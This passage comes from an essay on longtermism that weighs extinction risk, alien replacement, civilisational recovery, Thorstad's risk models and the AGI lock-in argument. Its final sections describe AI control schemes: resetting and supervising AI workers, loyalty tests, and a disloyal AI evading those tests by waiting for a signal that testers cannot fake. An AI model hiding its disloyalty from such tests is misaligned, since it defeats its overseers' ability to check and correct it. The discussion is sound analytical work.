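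A figure of about 50% is therefore best understood as an average over two very different possibilities. If the last step was easy, another civilisation is likely, provided that enough animals survive. If it was hard, the chance could be 10%, 1% or far less, and we cannot tell which from the human record.

### Would aliens fill the gap?

For his second figure, MacAskill cites two models of civilisations that spread between galaxies. Hanson and colleagues assume that such "grabby" civilisations appear at random places, at a rate that rises as a power of time because of the hard steps. Each expands in all directions at the same speed, visibly changes the region it occupies, and stops only where it meets another. It dies out only if a rival displaces it, and no independent civilisation like ours can arise inside its territory.

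The main evidence offered for grabby civilisations is that humans seem to have arrived early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. If a planet's chance of producing intelligence rises steeply with the time available, most advanced life should appear around long-lived stars, long after today. Grabby civilisations would explain our early date, because any species that evolves independently has to do so before they fill the universe.

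The model has three adjustable numbers. Hanson and colleagues take the power from the number of hard steps and the rate of appearance from the present date, which they treat as a typical time for an expanding civilisation to begin. They estimate the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no such civilisations. If expansion were slow, we would see many settled regions, most of which would look far larger than the full Moon. If civilisations expand at close to the speed of light, those near enough to see would usually have reached us already, and humans would not have evolved. They infer a speed of more than half that of light.

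They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies they use, neighbouring civilisations would be very roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart, and our descendants would meet one in about 200 million to two billion years. In their simulations, the expanding civilisations eventually fill all the available space. If the model is right, another civilisation would almost certainly settle our region, and a 50% chance is much too low.

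Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, reaches a similar result without counting hard steps. He uses the self-indication assumption, which treats our existence as evidence for theories that make observers like us more numerous. This favours a universe in which expanding civilisations are common, but not so common that one would already have overrun the Earth. Even if a search of the whole sky found none, his formula implies that they would eventually settle about 14% of the universe if they expanded at a tenth of the speed of light, 57% at a fifth and 95% at half. Our own region would have an even chance of being settled if they expanded at just under a fifth of the speed of light.

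Olson calls the self-indication assumption the weakest link in his argument. However uncertain someone is at first about how often such civilisations appear, the assumption narrows the answer to a range of about three orders of magnitude, based almost entirely on the fact that we exist. He compares this with a thought experiment in which a "presumptuous philosopher" is confident on these grounds that life is plentiful, and keeps betting on it as experimental evidence against it accumulates.

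The argument from earliness is also open to doubt. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle largely disappears if there were fewer than three hard steps and planets around the longest-lived stars are not habitable. Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. That would weaken this case for expanding aliens, but intelligence would also evolve more easily elsewhere, making it more surprising that none has visibly reached us.

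Alien civilizations may be more common than they appear. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread between stars without the huge energy use that astronomers look for, in which case settlers might be much closer than Hanson and colleagues suppose. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that natural selection on a cosmic scale may eliminate species that advertise themselves, or that intelligent species may hide for fear of being eliminated. Even if such species are common, they might never settle our region, and then they would not replace humanity after its extinction.

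MacAskill gives the same 50% chance of replacement by aliens whether a catastrophe sterilises the Earth or mammals survive but never produce another civilisation. But if mammals survived for a billion years without producing one, that would be evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve anywhere. Suppose intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to evolve, and that each kind of replacement, from Earth or from elsewhere, has a 90% chance if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 59%, rather than the 75% it would be if the two were independent. With equally good replacements, preventing extinction would keep 41% of its simple value instead of 25%. The two chances are less closely linked if Hanson and colleagues are right, since in their model one civilisation per million galaxies is enough to fill the universe.

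### Collapse without extinction

A catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million, roughly as many as were alive 3,000 years ago. If the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to today's level in under 500 years. At 0.1% a year, it would take under 5,000. Either delay is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of years for which the Earth should remain habitable. The effect on the far future therefore depends on whether the survivors recover at all, and whether they are then as likely to succeed as we are.

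History gives some reason to think that civilisation could recover from a collapse. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people without ending its states, farming or learning. People invented agriculture independently in several parts of the world, and survivors of a collapse would already have domesticated crops, books and cities full of refined metal. The evidence that industry would return is weaker, because it arose once, in Britain, and spread largely by imitation. Past societies that collapsed also had neighbours that were still intact, whereas a global collapse would leave nobody outside to help.

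Collapse may be worse for modern societies than for earlier ones. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that some kinds of complexity make a civilisation fragile, so that interacting failures could become a catastrophic or even existential risk. Rebuilding could also be harder than building was the first time, because people have already extracted much of the most accessible coal, oil and ore. The knowledge survivors inherit might compensate for this at first. In the comments on *fruit picking as an existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, its author notes that the difficulty might increase mainly when that inherited information runs out.

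According to the post, writers on the subject rarely define recovery. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* proposes defining it as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. Recovery in this sense returns people to danger, and their chance of flourishing is the chance of recovery multiplied by the chance of flourishing after it. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* models the process as moves between states, including extinction, a struggle for survival, preindustrial and industrial society, a dangerous period of advanced technology, and settlement of other planets and stars.

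A simpler version with invented numbers shows how much a collapse might reduce a civilisation's chance of lasting safety. Suppose a civilisation with dangerous technology has a 60% chance of reaching lasting safety, a 30% chance of collapsing and a 10% chance of dying out, and that 90% of collapses end in recovery. Allowing for repeated attempts, its chance of eventual safety is 0.6/(1 − 0.3 × 0.9), or 82%. After a collapse, the chance is nine-tenths of that, or 74%, so a collapse reduces it by a tenth as much as extinction would. If only half of collapses end in recovery, the chance starts at 71% and a collapse cuts it to 35%. The loss would be greater still if each rebuilding used up resources that the next one needed.

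Survivors who fail to recover may eventually die out like the herd of ten, through bad luck in a small population. *Quasi-stationary distributions and sharp metastable asymptotics for birth–death processes* (2026) deals with another danger, the strong Allee effect, in which a population tends to shrink once it falls below a threshold, for instance because its members struggle to find mates. Scattered bands of people could each be below the threshold even if their total number were large.

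A collapse could also have permanent effects even if the world fully recovered its wealth and technology. The new civilisation might have different values and institutions, better or worse than ours. If these kept changing as values have in the past, the difference would probably fade. But if a harsh regime happened to be in power when the new civilisation became able to make its institutions permanent, the collapse could have determined which values lasted.

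## Whether survival is a lasting state too

However permanent extinction is, preventing it has vast value only if humanity then goes on surviving for a very long time.

### Grounds for expecting a long future

Greaves and MacAskill begin with natural causes of extinction, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer from this record, in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, that the natural risk is probably below one in 87,000 a year. At that rate, a species would have a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years. At one in 14,000 a year, which they treat as almost ruled out, the chance would be less than one in a million. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests a risk below one in 870,000 a year.

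Other species provide a rough check on how long humanity might survive. Estimates of the average lifespan of a mammalian species range from 0.5 to 6 million years, and the average for hominins is about a million. Greaves and MacAskill expect humans to last longer because they have technology and live almost everywhere. They therefore also consider the frequency of mass extinctions, which happen once every 30 to 100 million years.

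Settling space would raise the limit much further. The Milky Way has well over 250 million rocky planets at a suitable distance from their stars, and some stars will shine for trillions of years. Greaves and MacAskill adopt estimates of a million years for a civilisation that stays on Earth, one to ten billion years for one in the Solar System, and ten trillion years for one across the galaxy. They know of no scientific obstacle to settling space and think it would be overconfident to rule it out.

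The evidence from past survival covers only natural risks. Ord puts these at one in 10,000 over the next century, but the total risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, nearly all of it from human activity. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer no similar guarantee against human-made dangers, and we can infer little from 200,000 years without engineered viruses about how long a species lasts once it has them.

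### Thorstad's constant-risk model

Many longtermists cite a high risk of extinction as a reason to work on preventing it. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk usually makes this work less valuable, because it shortens the future that the work would save.

He starts from a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity completes this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the centuries it can expect to complete gives

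expected value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is one in six, the future is worth 5*v*, the value of five more centuries. If *r* is one in 1,000, it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks alone. The chance that this saves humanity is *f*·*r*. If it does, the gain is the present century plus the expected future after it, which together come to *v*/*r*. The expected gain is *f*·*r* multiplied by *v*/*r*, so *r* cancels:

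gain = *f*·*v*

If the risk of extinction is one in six per century, cutting this century's risk by 10% gives a one-in-60 chance of gaining an average of six centuries. If the risk is one in 1,000 per century, the same cut gives a one-in-10,000 chance of gaining an average of a thousand centuries. The expected gain in both cases is a tenth of a century.

Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century. That is still a great deal, and Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk may be well worth doing. But reducing it by a trillionth of its current level would gain a trillionth of a century, or a hundredth of a life if ten billion people live in each century.

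The value of a cut of a fixed size does depend on *r*, but such a cut is worth less if the risk is high, as pessimists believe. Lowering the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point gains 0.1*v* if the risk is one in 1,000, but only 0.0006*v* if it is one in six.

Uncertainty about the rate raised the grant's expected value with Tarsney's nullifying events, where the grant's effect on the chance of survival was a fixed number, but it doesn't do so here. If *r* might be either 20% or one in a million, a 10% cut gains 0.1*v* in both cases, so the average gain is also 0.1*v*. Multiplying the average risk by the average length of the future gives a far larger figure, but only by combining the high risk from one case with the long future from the other.

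Thorstad then changes the model, for example by making later centuries worth more, to see whether an astronomical value reappears. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the *n*th century is worth *n*, *n*² or *n*³ times as much as the present one.

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
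| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* |

Growth raises the value of the future, but it also increases how much value is lost if risk is high, because the largest gains come in later centuries that humanity would then be unlikely to reach. The figures for cubic growth are based on expansion into space starting at once, and Thorstad warns that any delay would reduce them considerably.

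Exponential growth in value could overturn the model. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected total becomes infinite if value grows by 25% a century, or about 0.22% a year. Thorstad replies that such growth cannot continue indefinitely. If income per person kept rising at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 11,000 years.

He also considers an action that reduces the risk in every future century. If the risk starts at 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth gains only five-ninths of *v*. Permanently cutting it by nine-tenths gains 45*v*, because humanity would still last only about 50 centuries on average at the remaining risk of 2% per century.

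### How fast risk must fall

The chance of surviving every century is (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)…, where each *r* is the risk in one century. If the risk is constant, however small, the product shrinks to zero. It stays above zero only if the risks have a finite sum and none of them is 100%. This is because 1 − *r* is very close to e⁻ʳ when *r* is small, so the product of the later terms is roughly e to the power of minus the sum of their risks.

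Risk must therefore tend towards zero, although it may sometimes rise along the way, and it must fall quickly enough for its total over time to be finite. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, note that a risk proportional to 1/*t*ᵅ, where *t* is time, has a finite total if *α* is greater than 1 and an infinite total otherwise.

*What is existential security*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Ord's book, quotes his example of a risk schedule that succeeds. The risk is 1% this century and falls by a tenth each century after that, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. These risks add up to 10%, and the chance of surviving all of them is about 90.5%.

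In a second schedule, the risk is 1% in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. This risk falls faster at first than in the other schedule, but the sum of the risks over all centuries grows without limit, so humanity is certain to die out eventually. The table compares both schedules with a constant risk.

| Risk per century | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | A million years | A billion years | Forever |
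| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1% | 37% | Almost zero | Almost zero | 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the century | 95% | 91% | 85% | 0 |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On the middle schedule, the chance of survival stays above half for about 10³⁰ centuries, until long after the last stars have burned out. If physics limits how long any civilisation can last, a vast future doesn't require a chance of surviving forever, and a constant risk can be acceptable if it is tiny enough. In the forum post's calculation, a risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

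### Existential security and the time of perils

Ord calls lasting safety existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". This is a stronger condition than survival, because existential risk also includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. To reach existential security, humanity has to get through the immediate dangers and build safeguards against later ones. Ord compares the total risk over the whole future to a budget that all generations must share, so a century that takes large risks leaves less for the others.

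The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but, if humanity survives the present period, will fairly soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations in the universe acquire dangerous powers, and that some learn to limit their use of them while others perish.

Thorstad agrees that this hypothesis could restore an astronomical value. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and *s* in every century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* then gains

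*f*·*v*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *f*·*r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ · *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The first part, the benefit during the dangerous centuries, can never exceed *v*. The second is the chance that the cut saves humanity, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table gives the gain from a 10% cut when *r* is 20%. The first three rows are Thorstad's, and the last applies his formula to a risk low enough for humanity to last another billion years on average.

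| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |
| One in ten million | 160,000*v* | 27,000*v* | 2,900*v* | 3.7*v* |

The dangerous period has to be short, because at a risk of 20% per century humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of surviving 50 centuries. The risk afterwards also has to be extremely low. Yet the usual reason for pessimism is that technology has become so powerful, which suggests that risk will rise as technology becomes more powerful. Anyone who expects risk to fall needs to explain what will change.

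### Settling other worlds

Sagan thought every surviving civilisation must eventually travel into space, because a single catastrophe can destroy a species confined to one planet. Sandberg and Armstrong calculated how much protection separate settlements could give. If each has a probability *μ* of being lost in a given period, independently of the others, all *n* are lost together with probability *μ*ⁿ. A fixed number of settlements is still certain to be lost eventually. But if survivors replace lost settlements and the total keeps growing, even as slowly as the logarithm of time, the species has some chance of lasting forever. With a 10% risk to each settlement per century, about six settlements after a million years and ten after a billion would be enough.

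The calculation assumes that disasters strike each copy independently, but Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger to come from events that strike every copy at once. Thorstad raises a similar objection. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but on Ord's figures, removing all natural risk would lower total existential risk this century only from about 16.67% to 16.66%. Most of the rest comes from engineered diseases and from AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. Thorstad doubts that a Martian colony would be safe from people able to infect everyone on Earth, or from an AI in control of the Earth.

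He accepts that distance might protect people once they live around many stars. Nothing travels faster than light, so they could have years of warning, and distant systems might also be hard to conquer. But settling them would take many millennia. At a risk of 1% per century, about 60% of civilisations would survive 50 centuries, while at 20% almost none would. The prospect of interstellar settlement is therefore a much better reason to expect lasting survival if the present risk is moderate than if it is very high.

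### Safer technology

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has proposed a model in which risk falls as societies grow richer. As Thorstad sets it out, society divides its workers between producing goods to consume and making itself safer. Consumption raises the risk of extinction and safety work lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being, and they have more to lose from extinction. The best policy therefore moves increasing amounts of labour and research into safety. Risk may rise for several centuries, but under suitable conditions it then falls exponentially towards zero, fast enough for the sum of the risk over time to be finite.

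Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has several doubts. Pessimists mostly fear new technology rather than consumption. In the model, both sectors use technology, so the proof does not carry over if technology itself is the source of danger. Safety research can also create new risks. For example, technology that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also deflect them towards it, and Ord himself thinks that developing it may be a mistake. Finally, the result assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way. In reality, each country pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only part of the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

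A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that Aschenbrenner's conclusion rests mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and quickly. If so, the model shows how safe a society could become with very effective safety research, but gives little evidence that the research will be that effective.

Ord has a different reason to expect technological risk to fall. The number of dangerous technologies may be limited, and if progress reaches a limit, later centuries will not keep adding new ones. This answers the worry that risk must rise for as long as technology advances. But the technologies already discovered would still be dangerous, and people would have to keep that danger under control.

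### Better institutions

Sagan and Ord think that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may grow up to have virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. He also argues that some safety work would keep its value, because an institution or body of knowledge that reduces risk in one century can also reduce it in the next. Risk might then fall even if effort stayed constant.

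Thorstad replies that neither author explains why such virtues should develop quickly or how much they would reduce risk. Unity, for example, would give a world government only twenty times as many people to protect as the government of a country with 5% of the world's population, and India and China each have more than 15%. By this reckoning, reducing risk would be at most twenty times as important to a world government as to India's or China's, but pessimists need risk to fall by a factor of thousands. A government patient enough to care far more about distant generations than its voters do would probably lose their support. He also doubts that institutions founded today will still exist, or have successors, millions of years from now.

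The calculation about unity is weaker than it looks, because it measures how much a government would care about the risk, not how far the risk would fall. A government twenty times as motivated might take every cheap measure available, which would help greatly if those measures could remove most of the danger, but motivation hardly matters if nothing works. Still, Thorstad is right that a general hope for wiser government is not a forecast of a lasting fall in risk.

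He leaves out a more specific proposal, that an advanced AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every risk, saying that the questions it raises are too difficult for one paper. This proposal is many longtermists' main reason to expect lasting safety, so his argument is incomplete without an answer to it.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall thinks that a benevolent superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals might neutralise all the other threats. He also objects to treating the risk from AI as constant from year to year. Nuclear war can happen in any year in which the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligence may be a danger that humanity faces only once, or never if superintelligence is impossible.

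Rendall uses the *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, to show the effect of assuming a constant risk. The review used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall finds the first figure plausible but not the second. He would give a probability of 5% or 10% to some development that secures humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why he had chosen 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, he said it was his subjective judgement.

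### A small chance of lasting safety

Even a small probability of lasting safety can have a large effect on expected value. Yetter-Chappell (2025), in *Rule high stakes in, not out*, criticises Thorstad for setting aside the time of perils hypothesis because the arguments for it are inconclusive. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is one in ten million per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk gains 160,000*v*. A 1% chance that this is true contributes 1,600*v*, and any probability above about one in 1.6 million would contribute more than the 0.1*v* gained under the constant-risk model.

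Thorstad replies in a blog post, *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), that giving the hypothesis a probability like 1% requires an argument. He divides it into four claims: risk is now between 10% and 20% a century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. He argues that countless stories about the far future are equally specific, and since at most one can be true, most must have tiny probabilities. As an example, he invents a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he might give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

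He adds that longtermists make the same move repeatedly, since they also ask us to grant some probability that future populations will be enormous, that the future will be good, and that maximising expected value is the right way to choose. Each of these probabilities may reduce the expected benefit by a factor of ten or a hundred, and enough such reductions would eliminate even a very large advantage.

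Yetter-Chappell replies in the comments that his 1% was an illustration, and that the time of perils hypothesis is far more credible than endless carols. He is right that "inconclusive" does not mean "negligible". Thorstad's published paper does not show that the probability is low enough to ignore. He does argue for very low probabilities in his blog post, but there he compares the hypothesis with stories that nobody has any reason to believe.

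The hypothesis also requires only weaker assumptions than his four claims. The present risk does not have to be very high. If it were 1% a century and then fell to one in ten million, a 10% cut would still gain about 10,000*v*. The fall does not have to be sudden either. A commenter on Yetter-Chappell's essay notes that the risk in the *N*th century need only shrink in proportion to 1/*N*, which is plausible partly because surviving *N* centuries is evidence that the risk is low. If the risk started at one in six, then fell to one in 12, one in 18 and so on, humanity would have about a 6% chance of lasting a billion years, and a 10% cut in this century's risk would gain more than 14,000*v* within that time.

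Thorstad's fourth claim is much harder to do without. Suppose the risk falls to one in ten million after two centuries, but returns to 20% in one century out of every thousand, perhaps because a government collapses or someone invents a new weapon. Humanity would then last only about 5,000 centuries on average after reaching safety, and the gain from the 10% cut would fall from 160,000*v* to 80*v*. The gain reaches 160,000*v* only if whatever holds the risk down keeps working almost without interruption for hundreds of millions of years.

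## How an institution could be made to last for millions of years

No government has ever controlled anything without interruption for even ten thousand years. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that lasts for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Their argument does not require superintelligence. They do not expect such an institution to be possible as soon as AGI arrives, because the right kind of AI might take longer to develop.

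The argument has three steps. People could record detailed values and keep the record intact. AI systems could then carry out those values faithfully. An institution made of such systems could stop anyone from overthrowing it if it started with uncontested military and economic power.

All this concerns what is feasible, not what is likely. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they could not alter if they changed their minds. Most people might also reach similar views after thinking for long enough, in which case it would matter less who built the institution. Finnveden and colleagues also accept that one could reasonably argue that extinction will come within a million years, or that evolution will lead to whatever reproduces fastest. But they think it unlikely that the choices of intelligent beings will always be unpredictable a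 thousand years ahead.

### Why past regimes fell

Many rulers have wanted to keep power forever, and all of them have failed. Finnveden and colleagues attribute the failures to four main causes and argue that each could disappear.

One threat to an institution is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a society without invading it. Japan almost completely gave up guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no foreign intervention. None has ever existed, but the authors consider this only weak evidence that none ever will, because the technology to run one is fairly new.

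Ageing and death are another cause. In a summary of his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" for Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan calls succession the key to a totalitarian regime's longevity. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, agrees that these successions brought more reform-minded leaders to power. A regime could try to prevent this by keeping future leaders away from foreign ideas, but Caplan thinks it would then fall dangerously far behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its heirs safely. He therefore regards movement towards world government as the great political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession as the great technological danger. However, succession does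 not always bring reform, as North Korea has passed power from father to son twice and remains a dictatorship.

Caplan has estimated an 80% chance that Stalin would still rule Russia if he had found a way to live forever. Anders Sandberg disagrees in the interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Sandberg used a database of political leaders to estimate how age affects a ruler's chance of losing power. He found that without ageing, authoritarian leaders would rule for about sixteen years on average instead of about twelve. Few die at home in bed, and most are removed by the powerful people around them. Their risk of losing power is highest just after they take it, falls as they get rid of competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of age.

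Removing ageing adds only four years to the average reign because the other dangers remain. As a rough calculation, suppose that each danger has a constant yearly rate. An average reign of 12 years implies a combined rate of 1/12 a year. An average of 16 years without ageing implies a rate of 1/16 for everything else, so ageing contributes the difference, 1/48. A ruler who never aged but still faced the other dangers would have about one chance in 10²⁷ of lasting a thousand years. A ruler for whom ageing was the only danger would last 48 years on average. Only a ruler free of all these dangers could last indefinitely. The argument for lasting institutions depends on several causes of instability disappearing together, and Sandberg's estimate is of little use for judging that case.

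According to Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average age of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. The explanations he examines include longer lives and better strategies for staying in power.

New technology can also undermine a regime by favouring different values. Farming brought people into larger groups, which probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect such changes to stop once people have invented every major technology. The changes could stop much earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a weak rival overtake it.

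The last cause is internal rebellion. A regime can fall because its own forces turn against it or stand aside. In February 1917, soldiers ordered to control the crowds in Petrograd joined them instead, and the tsar soon abdicated. Less often, rebels win even though the regime's supporters keep fighting. Loyal AI soldiers and police would remove the danger of mutiny, and a regime with a large enough advantage in power would defeat any other rebels.

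### Storing values without loss

Writing preserves values for longer than memory does, but it leaves out much of what people think. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a moral problem that modern technology has created. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead. These could be whole-brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains, or newly designed AIs that have spent a long time asking the institution's founders how they would handle difficult cases. A stored mind could represent almost any goal, including preserving democracy, banning certain weapons or enforcing reverence for a particular religion.

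Computers store information as bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. The simplest way to protect a bit is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong if two of them flip or all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Three copies reduce the yearly risk from one in 100 to about one in 3,400. At the end of each year, a machine corrects any copy that disagrees with the majority, so errors do not build up. The table shows the chance that the majority is ever wrong.

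| Copies | One year | A million years | A billion years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 1,700 |
| 21 | 1 in 31 quadrillion | 1 in 31 billion | 1 in 31 million |

Going from 15 copies to 21 more than makes up for a period a thousand times as long. With just 39 copies, even an archive of 10¹⁶ bits, a little over a petabyte, would have about a one-in-17,000 chance of losing even one bit in a billion years. Real error-correcting codes are more efficient than plain copying. The noisy-channel theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, a fixed proportion of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as one likes for long enough messages.

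A mind also has to think, and one early mistake in a long computation can spoil everything that follows. The simplest protection is again a majority vote. Engineers can split the computation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass the most common result to the next. If the computation has *w* operations, the error rate of each must fall in proportion to 1/*w* to keep the overall risk the same. Every extra machine cuts the error rate by a roughly constant factor, so the number of machines for each operation grows only in proportion to log(*w*). The total number of operations, including the repeats, therefore grows in proportion to *w*·log(*w*), a result that dates back to John von Neumann's work in the 1950s. If *w* rose from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰, each operation would need only about twice as many machines.

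The calculations assume that errors are independent, but a meteorite that hits a computer destroys every bit in it at once, however the data is encoded. An institution would therefore keep complete copies in many distant places and replace any it lost. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy the record.

Finnveden and colleagues consider this step solid, and the mathematics supports their view. They see no good reason to think that AGI would need a quantum computer, which would be harder to protect from errors. However, a perfect record does not guarantee loyal behaviour, because a program that learns can change its goals even when error correction ensures that it runs exactly as written.

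### Acting on the stored values

Institutions have always had to work through people, who also want safety, status and sex. Finnveden and colleagues think AI systems could be more single-minded. Developers could test them in thousands of simulated emergencies, and might be able to read their thoughts directly. Copying human brains would be less reliable, because each copy of a selfish person might look after itself and conflict with the others.

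Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and a dominant institution would face an easier version of it than AI companies do. The institution would need only human-level systems, and because it could ban unaligned competitors, it could use methods too slow or expensive for a company racing its rivals. Its founders might also accept an AI that shared only most of their values, if the alternative was many human generations that each passed on its values imperfectly.

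If people build powerful AI without solving the alignment problem, ordinary human politics probably won't continue. The authors think misaligned AI systems would more likely rule the world, but they don't discuss whether that rule would be stable.

Even an aligned AI's goals might change as it learned the new facts and skills it needs to be useful. If its goals were stored in a separate part of the program, engineers could preserve that part and let the rest change. But human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, mixed up with everything else people know. If the same is true of AI, learning about the world could also alter its goals. Goals also depend on concepts, so an AI that must protect "persons" could behave very differently if its understanding of that word changed.

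As their main remedy, Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution keep consulting the original AI that its founders trusted. The institution stores this AI and never lets the stored copy learn anything. When a difficult decision comes up, it starts several fresh copies and gives each the necessary background, with the evidence in a different order for each. The copies compare their conclusions and vote.

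Other systems do the everyday work. They are meant to act as this slower process would recommend, and to ask when they don't know what that is. The institution resets them often. Where a task requires long experience, less experienced copies supervise the work. For example, an AI engineer might spend years on a design but would need approval for every new idea from copies that had thought about it much less. These copies might not be able to tell whether each idea was the best one, but they could block anything dangerous.

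The supervisors would also test the workers' loyalty. If the supervisors were at least as intelligent as the system they were testing, they could find and remove any clue that would let it recognise a test. But they couldn't fake every sign that a situation was real. A disloyal system could wait to act until it saw the factors of a particular enormous number, which it could easily check by multiplication but the testers would have no practical way to find. The paper therefore suggests close supervision whenever a system meets an unprecedented input, along with tools for reading its intentions from its internal computations. It suggests that an institution willing to make the necessary sacrifices could probably build AI transparent enough for such tools to work.

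Many of these methods would be seriously wrong to use on human minds, and might also be wrong to use on AI systems if those systems have experiences that matter morally. Finnveden and colleagues note that it might be possible to design minds that would not be harmed by resetting, and that an unscrupulous institution might not care whether they were harmed.

### Learning and unforeseen cases

Finnveden and colleagues are less certain of this step than of the other two. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, and they know of no credible argument that total stability is impossible. But they cannot list every possible source of drift and rule each one out.

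Voting protects the values of copied minds less well than it protects stored data. Bits on separate machines flip independently, but copies of the same mind have the same blind spots. If an argument would persuade one copy to abandon the founding values, it might persuade all of them, and a hundred votes would then be no safer than one. Presenting the evidence in different ways helps only when the copies are misled by how it is presented.

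The required reliability is also far higher than experience could confirm. With a one-in-a-million chance of fatal drift each year, an institution would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. To check that the rate was this low, it could run three million copies for a year each. If none of them drifted, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million under the conditions of the test. But a year-long test can't reveal a change that takes centuries of learning to develop, and the testers can include only the situations they think of.

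The original values also may not settle a new case. For example, the founders might create an institution to protect democracy, and centuries later people might become able to copy themselves as software. Giving every copy a vote would let anyone with enough computers win an election, but denying copies the vote would exclude millions of thinking beings. Even a perfect copy of the founders' minds would not contain the answer, because the founders never had to decide. It would have to form a new opinion, and it is unclear whether that would count as drift.

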